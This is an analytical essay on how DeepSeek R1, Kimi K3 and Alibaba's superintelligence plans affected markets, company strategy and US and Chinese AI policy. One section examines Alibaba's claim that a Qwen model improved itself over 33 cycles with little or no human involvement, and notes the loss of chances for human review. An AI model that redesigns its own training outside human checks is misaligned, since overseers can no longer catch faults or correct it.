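On Monday 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%. *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025) puts the loss in market value at $589 billion, and other outlets put it slightly higher. The loss was more than double the previous one-day record, which Nvidia itself had set in September. Broadcom, another chip designer, also fell 17%, and the Nasdaq index fell 3.1%, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. Power companies that had gained from the demand for data centres fell too, with McKenna reporting drops of 20% at Constellation and more than a quarter at Vistra.

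The facts that supposedly caused the fall were already public. DeepSeek had published the $5.576 million figure a month earlier and R1 a week earlier. Yet in the week of R1's release, Nvidia overtook Apple to become the most valuable listed company. Public attention grew over the weekend, as DeepSeek's app passed ChatGPT to become the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. The investors who sold on Monday were probably reacting to each other and to the headlines as much as to the model.

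Investors feared that American companies would buy fewer chips if a good model needed so little compute. Analysts at the broker Cantor, quoted by NBC DFW, expected better AI to increase the industry's demand for compute instead. The companies' spending plans supported Cantor's view. Microsoft had announced on 3 January, before R1, that it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its financial year. On 24 January Meta announced capital spending of $60 billion to $65 billion for 2025. In the first week of February, after the crash, Alphabet announced about $75 billion and Amazon about $100 billion. Meta raised its figure in April, and Alphabet did the same in July.

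Spending did not fall after R1's release, but it is much harder to show that R1 made it rise. Microsoft announced its plan before the release, and Meta announced its own only four days after, too soon to have planned a budget of that size in response. Alphabet and Amazon had been increasing their spending throughout 2024 and had customers waiting for capacity. There is no sign that R1 set the size of these budgets, though it may have made executives more determined to defend them in public.

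### OpenAI's release dates and testing

On the evening of the crash, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called R1 impressive, promised much better models and added, "we will pull up some releases", according to The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*. On 31 January OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model. The release looks like a direct response to R1, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes its o3-mini reasoning model generally available* (2025) cites a *Wired* report that OpenAI had brought the date forward because of R1.

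But Altman had already given that date in public. When he previewed the model in December, he said OpenAI planned to launch it around the end of January, Quartz reported. On 17 January, three days before R1 came out, he wrote on X that OpenAI had finalised o3-mini and would release it in about two weeks, which it did. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI's internal date had slipped into February and R1 prompted the company to return to the original date. In that case, R1 brought the release of an already finished model forward by some days, or perhaps a couple of weeks.

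Two days after o3-mini, OpenAI launched deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports. Altman had given no public date for it, so it is a better candidate than o3-mini for a release that OpenAI pulled forward, but nobody outside the company knows the original schedule. R1 had a more visible effect on how OpenAI presented its models. R1 had shown users its full reasoning from the start, and in early February OpenAI began to show more of o3-mini's. When users asked about open models, Altman also admitted that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history. The company published two open-weight models that August.

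The models of risky races predict that a leader who discovers a close rival will cut its testing. There is no public evidence that R1 had this effect on any American developer. Outside safety researchers tested o3-mini before R1's release. OpenAI had invited them in December, and Altman thanked them in the post of 17 January. When OpenAI released o3-mini, it also published a system card, its report on a model's risks and safeguards. *Reasoning in High Gear*, an article in a DeepLearning.AI newsletter, notes that o3-mini was the first OpenAI model to get a "medium" rating for the risk that it could act autonomously in harmful ways.

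The case of deep research is less clear. OpenAI published the deep research system card on 25 February, more than three weeks after its highest-paying subscribers got access. It said that it had done safety tests before the launch, and the late publication does not prove that those tests were short. OpenAI does not publish how long it planned to test either product, so outsiders would have trouble detecting a cut of a few days.

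DeepSeek published little about safety in January. The later version of its R1 paper rates the model's built-in safety as "moderate", about level with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. It also acknowledges that anyone can weaken a public model's protections by training it further.

### Washington and the case for export controls

On 27 January President Trump said that DeepSeek should be a "wake-up call" for American industry, though he welcomed the prospect of cheaper AI. The investor Marc Andreessen compared R1 to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched in 1957. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that R1 showed the race would be very competitive and that Trump had been right to rescind President Biden's executive order on AI safety. R1 gave the administration a new justification for that decision but cannot have caused it, because Trump rescinded the order on the day R1 came out and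 his party had promised to do so in its 2024 platform.

In Congress, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill on 29 January to cut American ties with Chinese AI development, and in February two members of the House proposed banning DeepSeek's app from government devices. The leaders of the House committee on China wrote to the White House asking it to consider restricting Nvidia's H20 chip. Their letter cited DeepSeek, so R1 probably contributed to the restriction that followed in April, but some officials had wanted one before R1's release.

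The best-known argument for tighter controls came from a competitor, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, written days after the crash, he argued that DeepSeek's models were roughly what one should have expected. He claimed that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls by a factor of about four each year as methods and chips improve. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet for "a few $10M's" 9 to 12 months before the essay, so a new model of the same quality should cost three to four times less. Amodei also judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet, by a gap equivalent to another twofold difference in cost. Together, these factors give an expected saving of about eight times, so he concluded that V3 was "on-trend at best".

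This conclusion depends on the numbers assumed. If Sonnet cost $30 million, an eightfold saving gives $3.75 million, and V3, at $5.6 million, was above the trend. If Sonnet cost $45 million, V3 was almost exactly on it. But the factor of four is Amodei's own guess. In 2020 his team had estimated a factor of 1.68 a year, counting only better algorithms. At that rate, a $30 million Sonnet implies a cost of about $9 million for V3, and DeepSeek would have beaten the trend comfortably. Amodei is more convincing when he rejects the popular claim that DeepSeek did for $6 million what cost American companies billions, because Sonnet had cost tens of millions. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips for the V3 run, but Amodei cited reports that it owned about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth around $1 billion.

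Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought R1 was less impressive than V3. He argued that the reinforcement learning stage that produces reasoning was new and still cheap, so any company with a strong base model could copy OpenAI's o1 for a while. He expected this to end once companies spent hundreds of millions of dollars on that stage.

Amodei argued that R1 made export controls more important. He wrote that companies spend savings from efficiency on training better models rather than keeping them. He expected AI better than almost all humans at almost everything to need millions of chips and most likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027. He thought China could smuggle tens of thousands of chips, but that a $100 billion purchase would be hard to hide. In his view, whether only the United States and its allies had AI this capable would therefore depend on good enforcement. He had already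 argued for stronger controls a few weeks before R1, so the release mainly changed the evidence he used.

Critics challenged different steps in Amodei's argument. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points out that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip hours, eleven times as many as V3, on better chips, and performed no better. It concludes that even the most effective controls cannot completely stop progress in the countries they target. Amodei's view is compatible with this, since he claimed only that controls could stop China from getting millions of chips. DeepSeek's own chief executive had said that bans on advanced chips were a bigger problem for the company than money, which suggests that the controls had some effect. A reader of the LessWrong post *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* asked why Amodei had passed over R1-Zero, and whether he was deliberately playing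 it down. R1-Zero is relevant because if reasoning can emerge without expensive human examples, a follower needs less to catch up.

404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* objected to Amodei's goal, which it described as life under all-powerful American-owned AI instead of Chinese-owned AI. Anthropic also stood to gain from a policy that held back its Chinese competitors. That is a reason to check Amodei's figures, but the most important one, Sonnet's exact cost, is private.

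### R1's effect inside China

The clearest changes of strategy after R1 came from DeepSeek's Chinese competitors. In February 2025 Baidu announced that it would make its chatbot free in April and publish the weights of its next main model by the end of June, although its founder, Robin Li, had long argued that closed models were better. In March it offered a reasoning model at what it said was half the price of R1. Moonshot had released a closed reasoning model on the same day as R1, but it attracted far less notice than DeepSeek's. In July Moonshot published its next major model, Kimi K2, with open weights.

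Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Max on 29 January, the first day of the Lunar New Year holiday, and claimed that it beat V3. The date suggests haste, but a company cannot train such a model in the nine days since R1's release, so R1 can only have affected when Alibaba announced it. Price cuts also began before R1, when DeepSeek set off a price war among Chinese developers in May 2024 with a cheap earlier model.

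The Chinese state's attention to DeepSeek began before the crash and grew quickly. The company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on the day R1 came out, and on 17 February he was one of the entrepreneurs who met Xi Jinping in Beijing. Local governments and state-owned companies also began to install DeepSeek's models. American alarm may have raised the company's standing at home, but its results would have brought it some official favour anyway.

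### Kimi K3 and the reaction in July 2026

When Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in mid-July 2026, investors immediately recalled DeepSeek. Nvidia's shares fell 1.2% that day, compared with 17% in January 2025, and the Nasdaq 100 fell about 1%, according to IBTimes Australia's *Moonshot AIs New Kimi K3 Model Sends Shockwaves Through Global Markets*. TSMC fell 7% despite a large rise in profits, and SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, fell 9%. Mint's *What to know about the Chinese AI models rattling US stocks* reports that a semiconductor index fell 10% over the week. K3 appeared only near the end of that week, so it cannot explain the whole decline.

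Investors had seen chip spending continue after R1, which may be why Nvidia suffered less. They also worried more about the American developers. The market analyst Tony Sycamore said the estimated value of OpenAI and Anthropic had fallen by $314 billion, though neither company was listed, so no share price can confirm this. Meanwhile, shares in SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, rose as much as 5.4%. *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026) attributes the rise to a belief that competition among developers would increase infrastructure spending. In 2025, the fear that such spending would fall had hurt Nvidia.

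Investors had less information about K3 than they'd had about R1. Moonshot had promised to publish K3's parameters by the end of the month, but until then outsiders could query the model but not download it. K3 scored well ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Moonshot's own tests. The Arena ranked K3 first, while the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it third, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026), a summary of *Wall Street Journal* reporting. Government tests found K3 far behind the leading American models, but only after the market had moved.

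Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had "seemingly" shrunk from months to weeks after new models from Moonshot and Alibaba. Alibaba owns Chow's newspaper, the *South China Morning Post*, and most measurements from 2026 put the lead much higher, at four to eight months. Officials in Washington were debating how tightly to control access to American frontier models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models in the United States, and how to get other countries to adopt American AI.

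The sharpest official response to Moonshot's K3 came on 22 July, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, accused the company of obtaining servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the United States bars from sale to Chinese firms, and of using such chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". He also accused it of distilling Fable, meaning it had trained K3 on the American model's answers. Stan (2026) reports in *White House* that officials had been examining for months whether Chinese firms obtained advanced chips through foreign subsidiaries, so K3 added urgency to an existing inquiry. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed a ban and argued that the United States should embrace Chinese AI.

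Kratsios made his accusations in a post on X, and whether they are true affects what K3 implies for policy. If Moonshot trained K3 on GB300s in Thailand, the model is evidence that export controls are not fully enforced. If it did not, a Chinese developer came close to the frontier without the chips the controls are meant to deny it.

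## Alibaba's plan for artificial superintelligence, 2025–2026

On 24 September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, told the company's annual cloud conference in Hangzhou that AGI now seemed inevitable and that AI would go on to become superintelligent. Alibaba is best known for online shopping, but it also runs China's largest cloud business and develops the Qwen models. Nobody could test Wu's aim the way anyone could test R1, the model that had alarmed American investors. He also presented a spending plan and argued at length for renting computers from Alibaba.

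According to NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence*, published that October, Alibaba was the first established Chinese technology giant to refer explicitly to AGI and ASI. That may be right for ASI, but Wu had already told investors in February 2025 that AGI was Alibaba's main goal. Rivals could have known about the AGI goal for seven months.

### The speech of September 2025

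Wu divided the development of superintelligence into three stages, according to the English transcript in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025). In the first, AI learns from humans. The internet had put most human knowledge into digital form, and models trained on it learned to hold conversations and then to reason in several steps. In the second stage, which Wu said had already begun, AI acts autonomously towards goals that people set. It breaks a task into parts and uses software or machines to carry them out. Wu thought coding ability would determine how much AI could do at this stage, because an agent that writes its own programs can do the work of an engineering team.

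In the third stage, AI improves itself and surpasses humans. Wu named two conditions. First, AI would need raw data from the physical world instead of people's summaries of it. For example, he said, a car company plans next year's model from customer surveys, but an AI with direct access to all the data from its vehicles could design a better car. Second, AI would have to build its own training infrastructure, improve its data supply and redesign its architecture. He expected an early form of ASI to emerge from many cycles of self-improvement. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems do the research that makes their successors more capable.

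Wu gave no date for ASI and did not mention safety testing. He predicted that ASI would help cure diseases, find new materials and make interstellar travel possible. He asked how people would live alongside an intelligence greater than their own, and answered that Alibaba was optimistic.

Much of the rest of the speech was about Alibaba's products. Wu predicted that large models would replace today's operating systems, and he wanted Qwen to become the "Android" of AI, free for developers to build on. He thought each person might eventually have dozens or hundreds of agents working around the clock, all of which would need computing power. Wu thought only five or six "super AI clouds" in the world would be able to supply it, and Alibaba intended to be one of them. Even the car example suits a cloud company, since a manufacturer that collects all the data from its vehicles has to store and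 process it.

He also confirmed a plan to spend 380 billion yuan, about $52 billion, on AI infrastructure over three years, with more to follow. He said that by 2032 Alibaba's data centres would use ten times as much energy as in 2022.

### What rivals could check in 2025

Alibaba would lose little if it never tried to build ASI, so rivals could learn less from that stated aim than from the rest of the speech. Some of the remaining parts were more informative than others.

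The 380 billion yuan pledge was the easiest part of the plan to check. Alibaba had announced it in February 2025, and the September speech added only a promise to spend more. The pledge works out at about 127 billion yuan a year, and Alibaba reported capital spending of about 120 billion yuan over the four quarters to September 2025, close to the planned rate. The pledge was modest by American standards, because Meta alone planned to spend $60 billion to $65 billion in 2025, more than Alibaba had promised for all three years.

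Rivals could learn much less from the energy target. Wu did not say how much energy Alibaba's data centres had used in 2022, so nobody can work out what ten times that amount would be.

Alibaba also promised its first cloud regions, or groups of data centres, in Brazil, France and the Netherlands. A year later, *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事* (李, 2026) reported that the company had listed France among the places where it would expand and had promised a first region in the Netherlands within the next 12 months. The Dutch region had apparently not opened by then. Such a delay matters little by itself, but it shows that rivals can test a promise about data centres even when they cannot test one about superintelligence.

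Alibaba released a new model, Qwen3-Max, on the day of the speech. A preview version stood third on the Arena's public ranking. The company also claimed that a reasoning version, still in training, had answered every question correctly in two mathematics competitions, AIME 25 and HMMT. Outsiders could not repeat that test. They could not download Qwen3-Max either, despite the comparison with Android. In August 2026, Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, which The Decoder's *Alibaba’s open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks* (2026) describes as the first model in the company's top "Max" class to be open.

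### Conviction or sales pitch

Alibaba's shares rose about 9% in Hong Kong on the day of the speech, to their highest in almost four years. It is hard to say how much of the rise was due to the superintelligence plan, because investors also heard that day about Qwen3-Max, the foreign data centres, the prospect of extra spending and a partnership with Nvidia on software for robots.

Analysts disagreed about how to interpret Wu's speech. Afra Wang (2025), in *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou*, treated it as a break with the way large Chinese technology companies talk. Their executives usually promise to help other industries and seldom discuss machines that surpass humans. She traced some of this caution to 2020, when regulators stopped the stock market listing of Alibaba's affiliate Ant after Alibaba's co-founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in a speech. Wu rarely speaks in public. But Afra Wang had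 just spent five weeks among Chinese AI companies, where she found founders who constantly talked about AGI without much believing in it. They were watching Silicon Valley closely and were ready to copy its next breakthrough.

Irene Zhang, an editor of the newsletter ChinaTalk, told NBC News that Wu's vision of AGI and ASI was "directly based on Alibaba's business model". Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace agreed that the company was really selling cloud services. Jordan Schneider, who runs ChinaTalk, thought Wu seemed sincere, but argued in his introduction to Afra Wang's essay that Alibaba's share price best explained the new language. Investors around the world were rewarding companies with large plans for AI, so Alibaba's leaders had a strong incentive to sound ambitious.

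Helen Toner, then interim director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, disputed the idea that China cared only about applications. She said that some Chinese researchers and parts of the government had long been interested in AGI and superintelligence, though among companies she associated that interest mainly with smaller ones such as DeepSeek. In her account, Wu made the existing interest more visible by attaching a very large company's name to it.

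These readings are compatible, since a chief executive can believe in superintelligence and also use the idea to sell computing power. It would help a rival to know whether Alibaba would spend differently if Wu did not believe in it. The 380 billion yuan plan doesn't settle this, because demand from paying customers was reason enough to build the data centres. Spending on research that no customer is asking for would be better evidence that his belief affects the company's decisions.

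In January 2026, four months after Wu's speech, Lin Junyang, then the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen, described a shortage of the compute that a race to superintelligence would need. Speaking at a summit in Beijing, partly translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), he estimated that the United States had ten to a hundred times as much compute as China. He said American developers could devote a great deal of it to the next generation of models, while serving customers used up most of what his side had.

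### The speech of September 2026

Wu returned to the conference on 22 September 2026, as American executives were debating whether to slow down. He spoke mostly about "machine thinking", which he estimated at less than 3% of all human thinking. He expected it to reach 1,000 times the human total, an increase of more than 30,000-fold. Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold* (2026) reports his prediction that machines would eventually do 99.9% of all cognitive work. There is no agreed way to measure thinking, so these figures are better read as a claim that demand for Alibaba's services could grow a lot.

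Alibaba was still aiming for superintelligence. Wu said the Qwen team would train a model with 5 to 10 trillion parameters as part of its pursuit of ASI, according to Khaleej Times' *Alibaba deepens AI push with new chip, bigger model; shares jump 5%* (2026). But Alibaba's English press release (2026) does not mention superintelligence. That omission would be strange if the company had wanted the aim to impress or frighten American rivals.

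The main promises were more specific than those of 2025:

| Subject | What Alibaba announced | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Next model | Qwen 4 is in training | Whether Alibaba releases it |
| Later models | Qwen 4.5 and Qwen 5 will grow to 5–10 trillion parameters, from 2.4 trillion in Qwen3.8-Max | The size, but only if Alibaba publishes the weights |
| Data centres | More than 20 gigawatts of capacity by 2032 | Building permits, power contracts, satellite images and accounts, over several years |
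| Chips | The Zhenwu V900 has three times the performance of the M890, released in May, and up to 500,000 can work in one cluster | Nothing until customers have the chip; mass production is due in early 2027 |

Outside evidence so far supports the first row. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 Max (0902)* lists Qwen4 Max as a newer release from Alibaba. Qwen 4 must therefore have been in training, or finished, by the time of the speech or very soon after. This doesn't show whether the larger models will follow.

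The target of 20 gigawatts is easier to check than the energy target of 2025 because it is an absolute number. It is also very large compared with the spending Alibaba has promised. Nvidia's Jensen Huang estimated in August 2025 that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion, including chips. At that price, 20 gigawatts would cost at least $1 trillion. Alibaba should spend much less, since it already owns some of this capacity, makes some of its own chips and will use part of the capacity for ordinary cloud services. But even at a quarter of Huang's lower figure, 20 gigawatts would cost $250 billion, nearly five times the three-year plan of 2025. If Alibaba is serious, rivals should see the spending in its accounts well before 2032.

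The V900 is relevant to judging how well the export controls work. Wu called it China's most powerful domestic AI chip. Its specifications list 216 gigabytes of memory but don't show how many working chips T-Head, Alibaba's chip design company, can get from a factory. The press release also doesn't name the chips on which Qwen 4 was being trained. Wu admitted that demand would far outpace what Alibaba could supply in the medium and long term. Alibaba's shares rose 5.1% that day, to their highest in a month.

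### The claim that Qwen improved itself

In 2026, Alibaba said that Qwen3.8-Max had spent more than a month improving itself, a claim that concerned the third stage of Wu's roadmap. According to the company, the model designed training procedures, produced and checked data, ran experiments and diagnosed its own errors. Alibaba said that after 33 cycles, the model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, had risen from 40 to 45.

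Reports differ on how much people helped. IT之家's *阿里 Qwen4 和下代视频模型训练中，Qwen4.5 后模型将扩展至 5-10T 参数* (2026), a report from the conference, says Alibaba claimed "zero" human participation. Khaleej Times reports that Wu spoke of limited human involvement. Both could be true if people set up the process and judged the result but stayed out of the individual cycles. The difference matters for safety because people who review each cycle have 33 chances to notice that something has gone wrong.

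In its press release, Alibaba attributed the five-point gain to both autonomous training and "post-training techniques", a broad term for training done after a model has learned from its main body of text. Every large developer uses such techniques. Alibaba did not estimate how far its engineers could have raised the score on their own in the same month with the same compute, so the model's contribution is unclear.

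It also gives only the first and last scores. Five points over 33 cycles averages 0.15 points per cycle, but for recursive self-improvement the trend matters more than the average. Progress could accelerate if each improved version finds further improvements faster than the last, but if the easy gains come first and then run out, the process is closer to ordinary tuning carried out by a machine. According to IT之家, Alibaba counted 33 "effective" cycles, which does not tell us how many others failed.

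Outside testing could confirm Alibaba's scores, but the available results are hard to compare with them. The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher* reports that Artificial Analysis gave Qwen3.8 Max 56 points in August, one fewer than Kimi K3. Artificial Analysis has since changed the tests in its index more than once, and version 5.0.2 gives the September release of Qwen3.8 Max 34 points, below the median of 44 for comparable models. The fall from 56 to 34 mostly reflects different tests, so neither figure confirms or refutes a rise from 40 to 45 on whichever version Alibaba used. Even a confirmed score would show only that the model had improved, not who or what had improved it.

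Researchers could learn more by comparing the model's weights before and after the 33 cycles. They have the weights of the August model, but Artificial Analysis classifies the September release as proprietary.

Some earlier demonstrations of the skills that self-improvement requires make the claim more plausible. In August the Qwen team gave Qwen3.8-Max a research paper on choosing training data but none of its code. The Decoder reports that over about five days the model reproduced the paper's six main results, tried 18 ideas of its own and beat the paper's method by 2.7 points on a mathematics test. The model also finished ahead of 458 of 526 human teams in a machine learning contest. But the Qwen team reported all these results itself, and the contest ran on a platform that Alibaba owns.

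If the claim is true, it matters more for safety lead time than the promised size of Qwen 5. A developer that automates part of its research may reach dangerous capabilities sooner without hiring anyone or buying more chips, and outsiders would see little of this progress. In its press release, Alibaba describes security tools for customers who use AI agents but reports no safety tests of the model that was changing itself.

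### Effects on American rivals

In NBC News's account, the American response to Wu's 2025 speech came from researchers. The article also mentions a draft bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would help Congress judge whether AI systems could reach superintelligence. The senators announced it on 29 September, five days after the speech, but the article does not connect the two. Five days is very little time to draft a bill, and the senators had American reasons to worry about superintelligence, since in May 2023 OpenAI had published proposals for governing it.

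American spending plans were also much larger than Alibaba's before Wu's speech. Two days earlier, OpenAI and Nvidia had announced plans to build at least 10 gigawatts of data centres, so they could not have been responding to him. Alibaba's plan to spend $52 billion over three years gave them little reason to add more.

In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported on a White House memo alleging that Alibaba helped the Chinese military target the United States, which Alibaba denied. The allegation concerned services and customer data, so it doesn't count as a response to the superintelligence plan. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of using banned chips, in response to a model that Americans could already use. Both complaints were about a Chinese company's alleged conduct rather than what it said it wanted to build.

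Wu's first speech may have affected arguments more than budgets. Ten days earlier, The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) had called the idea of an escalating race to AGI powerful but misleading. After the speech, it was harder to claim that no large Chinese company was racing to AGI, although Beijing's own plans still concentrated on applications. An American executive who wants to justify moving faster can now quote Wu, but that is a prediction about how people might use the speech, not evidence that a developer has shortened its tests or bought more chips because of it.

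Wu's claim that only five or six cloud platforms would survive could make the race seem more decisive, giving rivals who believed it more reason to hurry even if they doubted that Alibaba could build superintelligence. But American cloud companies had been investing on similar assumptions for years, so they probably learned little from it.

### Effects on Chinese rivals

Most of Alibaba's Chinese competitors had committed to AGI before Wu did, so his speech can't explain their stated aims. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) had all named it as their goal, and ByteDance had started a long-term AGI research programme called Seed Edge in January 2025. Among the largest companies, Tencent was the better test of whether Wu had changed how Chinese executives talk. At the AGI-Next summit, which Zhipu co-hosted in January 2026, Tencent's Yao Shunyu spoke about obstacles. He named lithography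 machines, the weak Chinese market for business software and a shortage of people willing to take risky bets on new methods. He said Chinese teams could quickly reproduce something once others had proved it possible, but still preferred safer problems.

In November 2025, after Wu's speech, Tencent said its capital spending for the year would be lower than planned because it could not get enough AI chips. The *Financial Times* reported in December that ByteDance planned to spend about 160 billion yuan in 2026, up from about 150 billion in 2025. Neither change looks like a reaction to the speech. Tencent's shortfall shows that a Chinese company may be unable to speed up even if a rival's announcement makes it want to, and ByteDance's increase was small for a company whose AI services were growing quickly.

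Competition among Chinese developers can also explain some of Alibaba's announcements. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is larger than Qwen3.8-Max, and a model with 5 to 10 trillion parameters would put Alibaba well ahead in size. The Next Web's *Alibaba unveils Qwen3.8-Max, its most capable model, closing on Moonshot in size* describes the rapid releases as a way to keep attention on Alibaba whenever a rival claims the lead. Open-weight models also bring developers to Alibaba Cloud, which charges for the computers that run them. Alibaba had Moonshot to overtake and cloud customers asking for more capacity than it could supply, so it would probably have planned larger models and more data centres whatever American companies said about superintelligence.

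## American declarations about winning and China's response

Between November 2024 and October 2026, American officials and companies made six prominent declarations about leading the world in advanced AI. Several cited China as a reason to hurry, but hardly any included evidence of what China was trying to build. Chinese policy changed over those two years, though many of the changes continued older plans or responded to American export controls.

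### Six declarations

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) gives Congress non-binding advice on the security effects of trade with China. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress*, published in November 2024, was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, named after the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. The commission wanted Congress to fund multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary to give the industry's supplies a "DX rating", which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others.

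The commission defined AGI as systems as good as or better than humans in every cognitive domain, which would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Matching humans is a much lower threshold than surpassing the best of them at everything, so Congress could not have used this definition to tell when the programme had succeeded.

The commission's findings about China were less urgent than its recommendation. It judged that the United States led in advanced chips, total compute and AI models, and that China was having "mixed success". Its most worrying fact was a change in a ranking of language models. According to InformationWeek's *The New Cold War*, American models held the top four places in April 2024, but by June they held only the top two, and Chinese-backed companies held the next five. This is evidence that Chinese companies were catching up, but they could do that without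 a state programme to build AGI. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, but the full report mentions AGI only where it recommends that the United States pursue it.

The following February, two other commissioners told Axios (2025) that everyone was heading towards AGI and stressed the advantage of getting there first. That advantage would be a reason to hurry even if China were doing nothing, so in Richardson's equation it belongs in g, the term for motives that don't depend on the rival. By November 2025 Congress had not created the programme. The commission's next annual report called for a national push to stay ahead of China in quantum technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025).

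The Stargate data-centre venture was announced at the White House in January 2025, a day after DeepSeek released R1. OpenAI promised that Stargate would secure American leadership in AI, and Trump named China as a competitor, but neither said what China was building. Stargate cannot have been a response to R1, because the press had reported in March 2024 on plans for an OpenAI supercomputer of the same name.

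Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, set up a superintelligence laboratory on 30 June 2025, about three months after the disappointing release of Llama 4. He did not mention China in his public letter on superintelligence a month later. He was hiring researchers from OpenAI and Google at the time, and catching up with those companies is a sufficient reason for the laboratory.

The White House published *Winning the Race*, a plan with more than 90 actions, on 23 July 2025. The administration described "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" as a national security imperative. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* quotes that phrase critically. The administration expected the country with the largest AI ecosystem to set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits, so it cared about adoption as well as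 capability. The plan told officials to counter Chinese influence in international bodies and to test Chinese models for censorship, but it gave no estimate of how close Chinese developers were to American ones.

In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which he compared in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The commission had used similar wording for a different goal. Trump told the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data and use them to train AI for research. His order mentions a race for technological dominance but does not name China.

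The last of the six was the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October 2026. He modelled it on the Space Force and put his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge. Five days earlier he had ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allowed, as Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* reports. Clayton argued for the new body by saying that "the risk of not being first is high" and that coming second would increase both "identified and unidentified risks", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). He cited no intelligence about China, and nobody can check his claim about unidentified risks.

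The Force's first tasks are to report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI and to review the government's current mechanisms for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Trump also told it to consult consumers and religious organisations. Washington had set up a task force to coordinate policy, but a Chinese official who read only the announcement might think it had started a programme to build superintelligence.

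### China's older plans

AI Plus, the main Chinese policy of this period, promotes the use of AI throughout the economy. Premier Li Qiang announced it in March 2024, eight months before the USCC called for an American AGI programme. In August 2025 the State Council set targets for AI devices, agents and similar applications to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), which the USCC published, traces the policy to China's 2017 AI plan, which already promoted AI in manufacturing, healthcare, transport, public administration and the military. American declarations cannot have caused the policy, which predates them, but they may have made Chinese officials keener to meet its targets.

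An event outside China did influence the 2017 plan. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go before a huge Asian audience. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government later told the *New York Times* that the match was a kind of Sputnik moment for the government. If the professors were right, this public demonstration of AlphaGo's strength influenced Chinese policy more than any of the six later declarations appears to have.

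China's effort to make its own chips also predates the export controls. The state set up a national chip fund in 2014, and its 2015 plan, Made in China 2025, included targets for domestic production. The 2022 controls made self-sufficiency more urgent and gave Chinese chipmakers customers who could no longer buy the best Nvidia products. In May 2024 the state added a third phase to the fund, worth 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), roughly as much as the first two phases combined.

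In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's Politburo that China should rely on itself in AI, overcome its weakness in advanced chips and basic software, and concentrate on applications. That October the party's recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies, and for AI Plus across the economy. Export controls best explain the extra urgency about chips, since chips are what the United States withholds. Luong reports that local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia also helped by offering to cut cloud companies' power bills by up to half.

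### Chinese steps that answered American words or actions

The clearest reported case of American words affecting Chinese policy is from July 2025, when the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, gave a television interview. He said that the United States would not sell China its best, second-best or even third-best chips, and that it wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. The *Financial Times* reported in August that senior Chinese officials found this insulting and that regulators then discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20. But Lutnick was explaining an actual change in what China could buy, and Beijing already wanted to build up its own chip industry, so his remarks probably affected the timing and tone of China's policy more than its direction.

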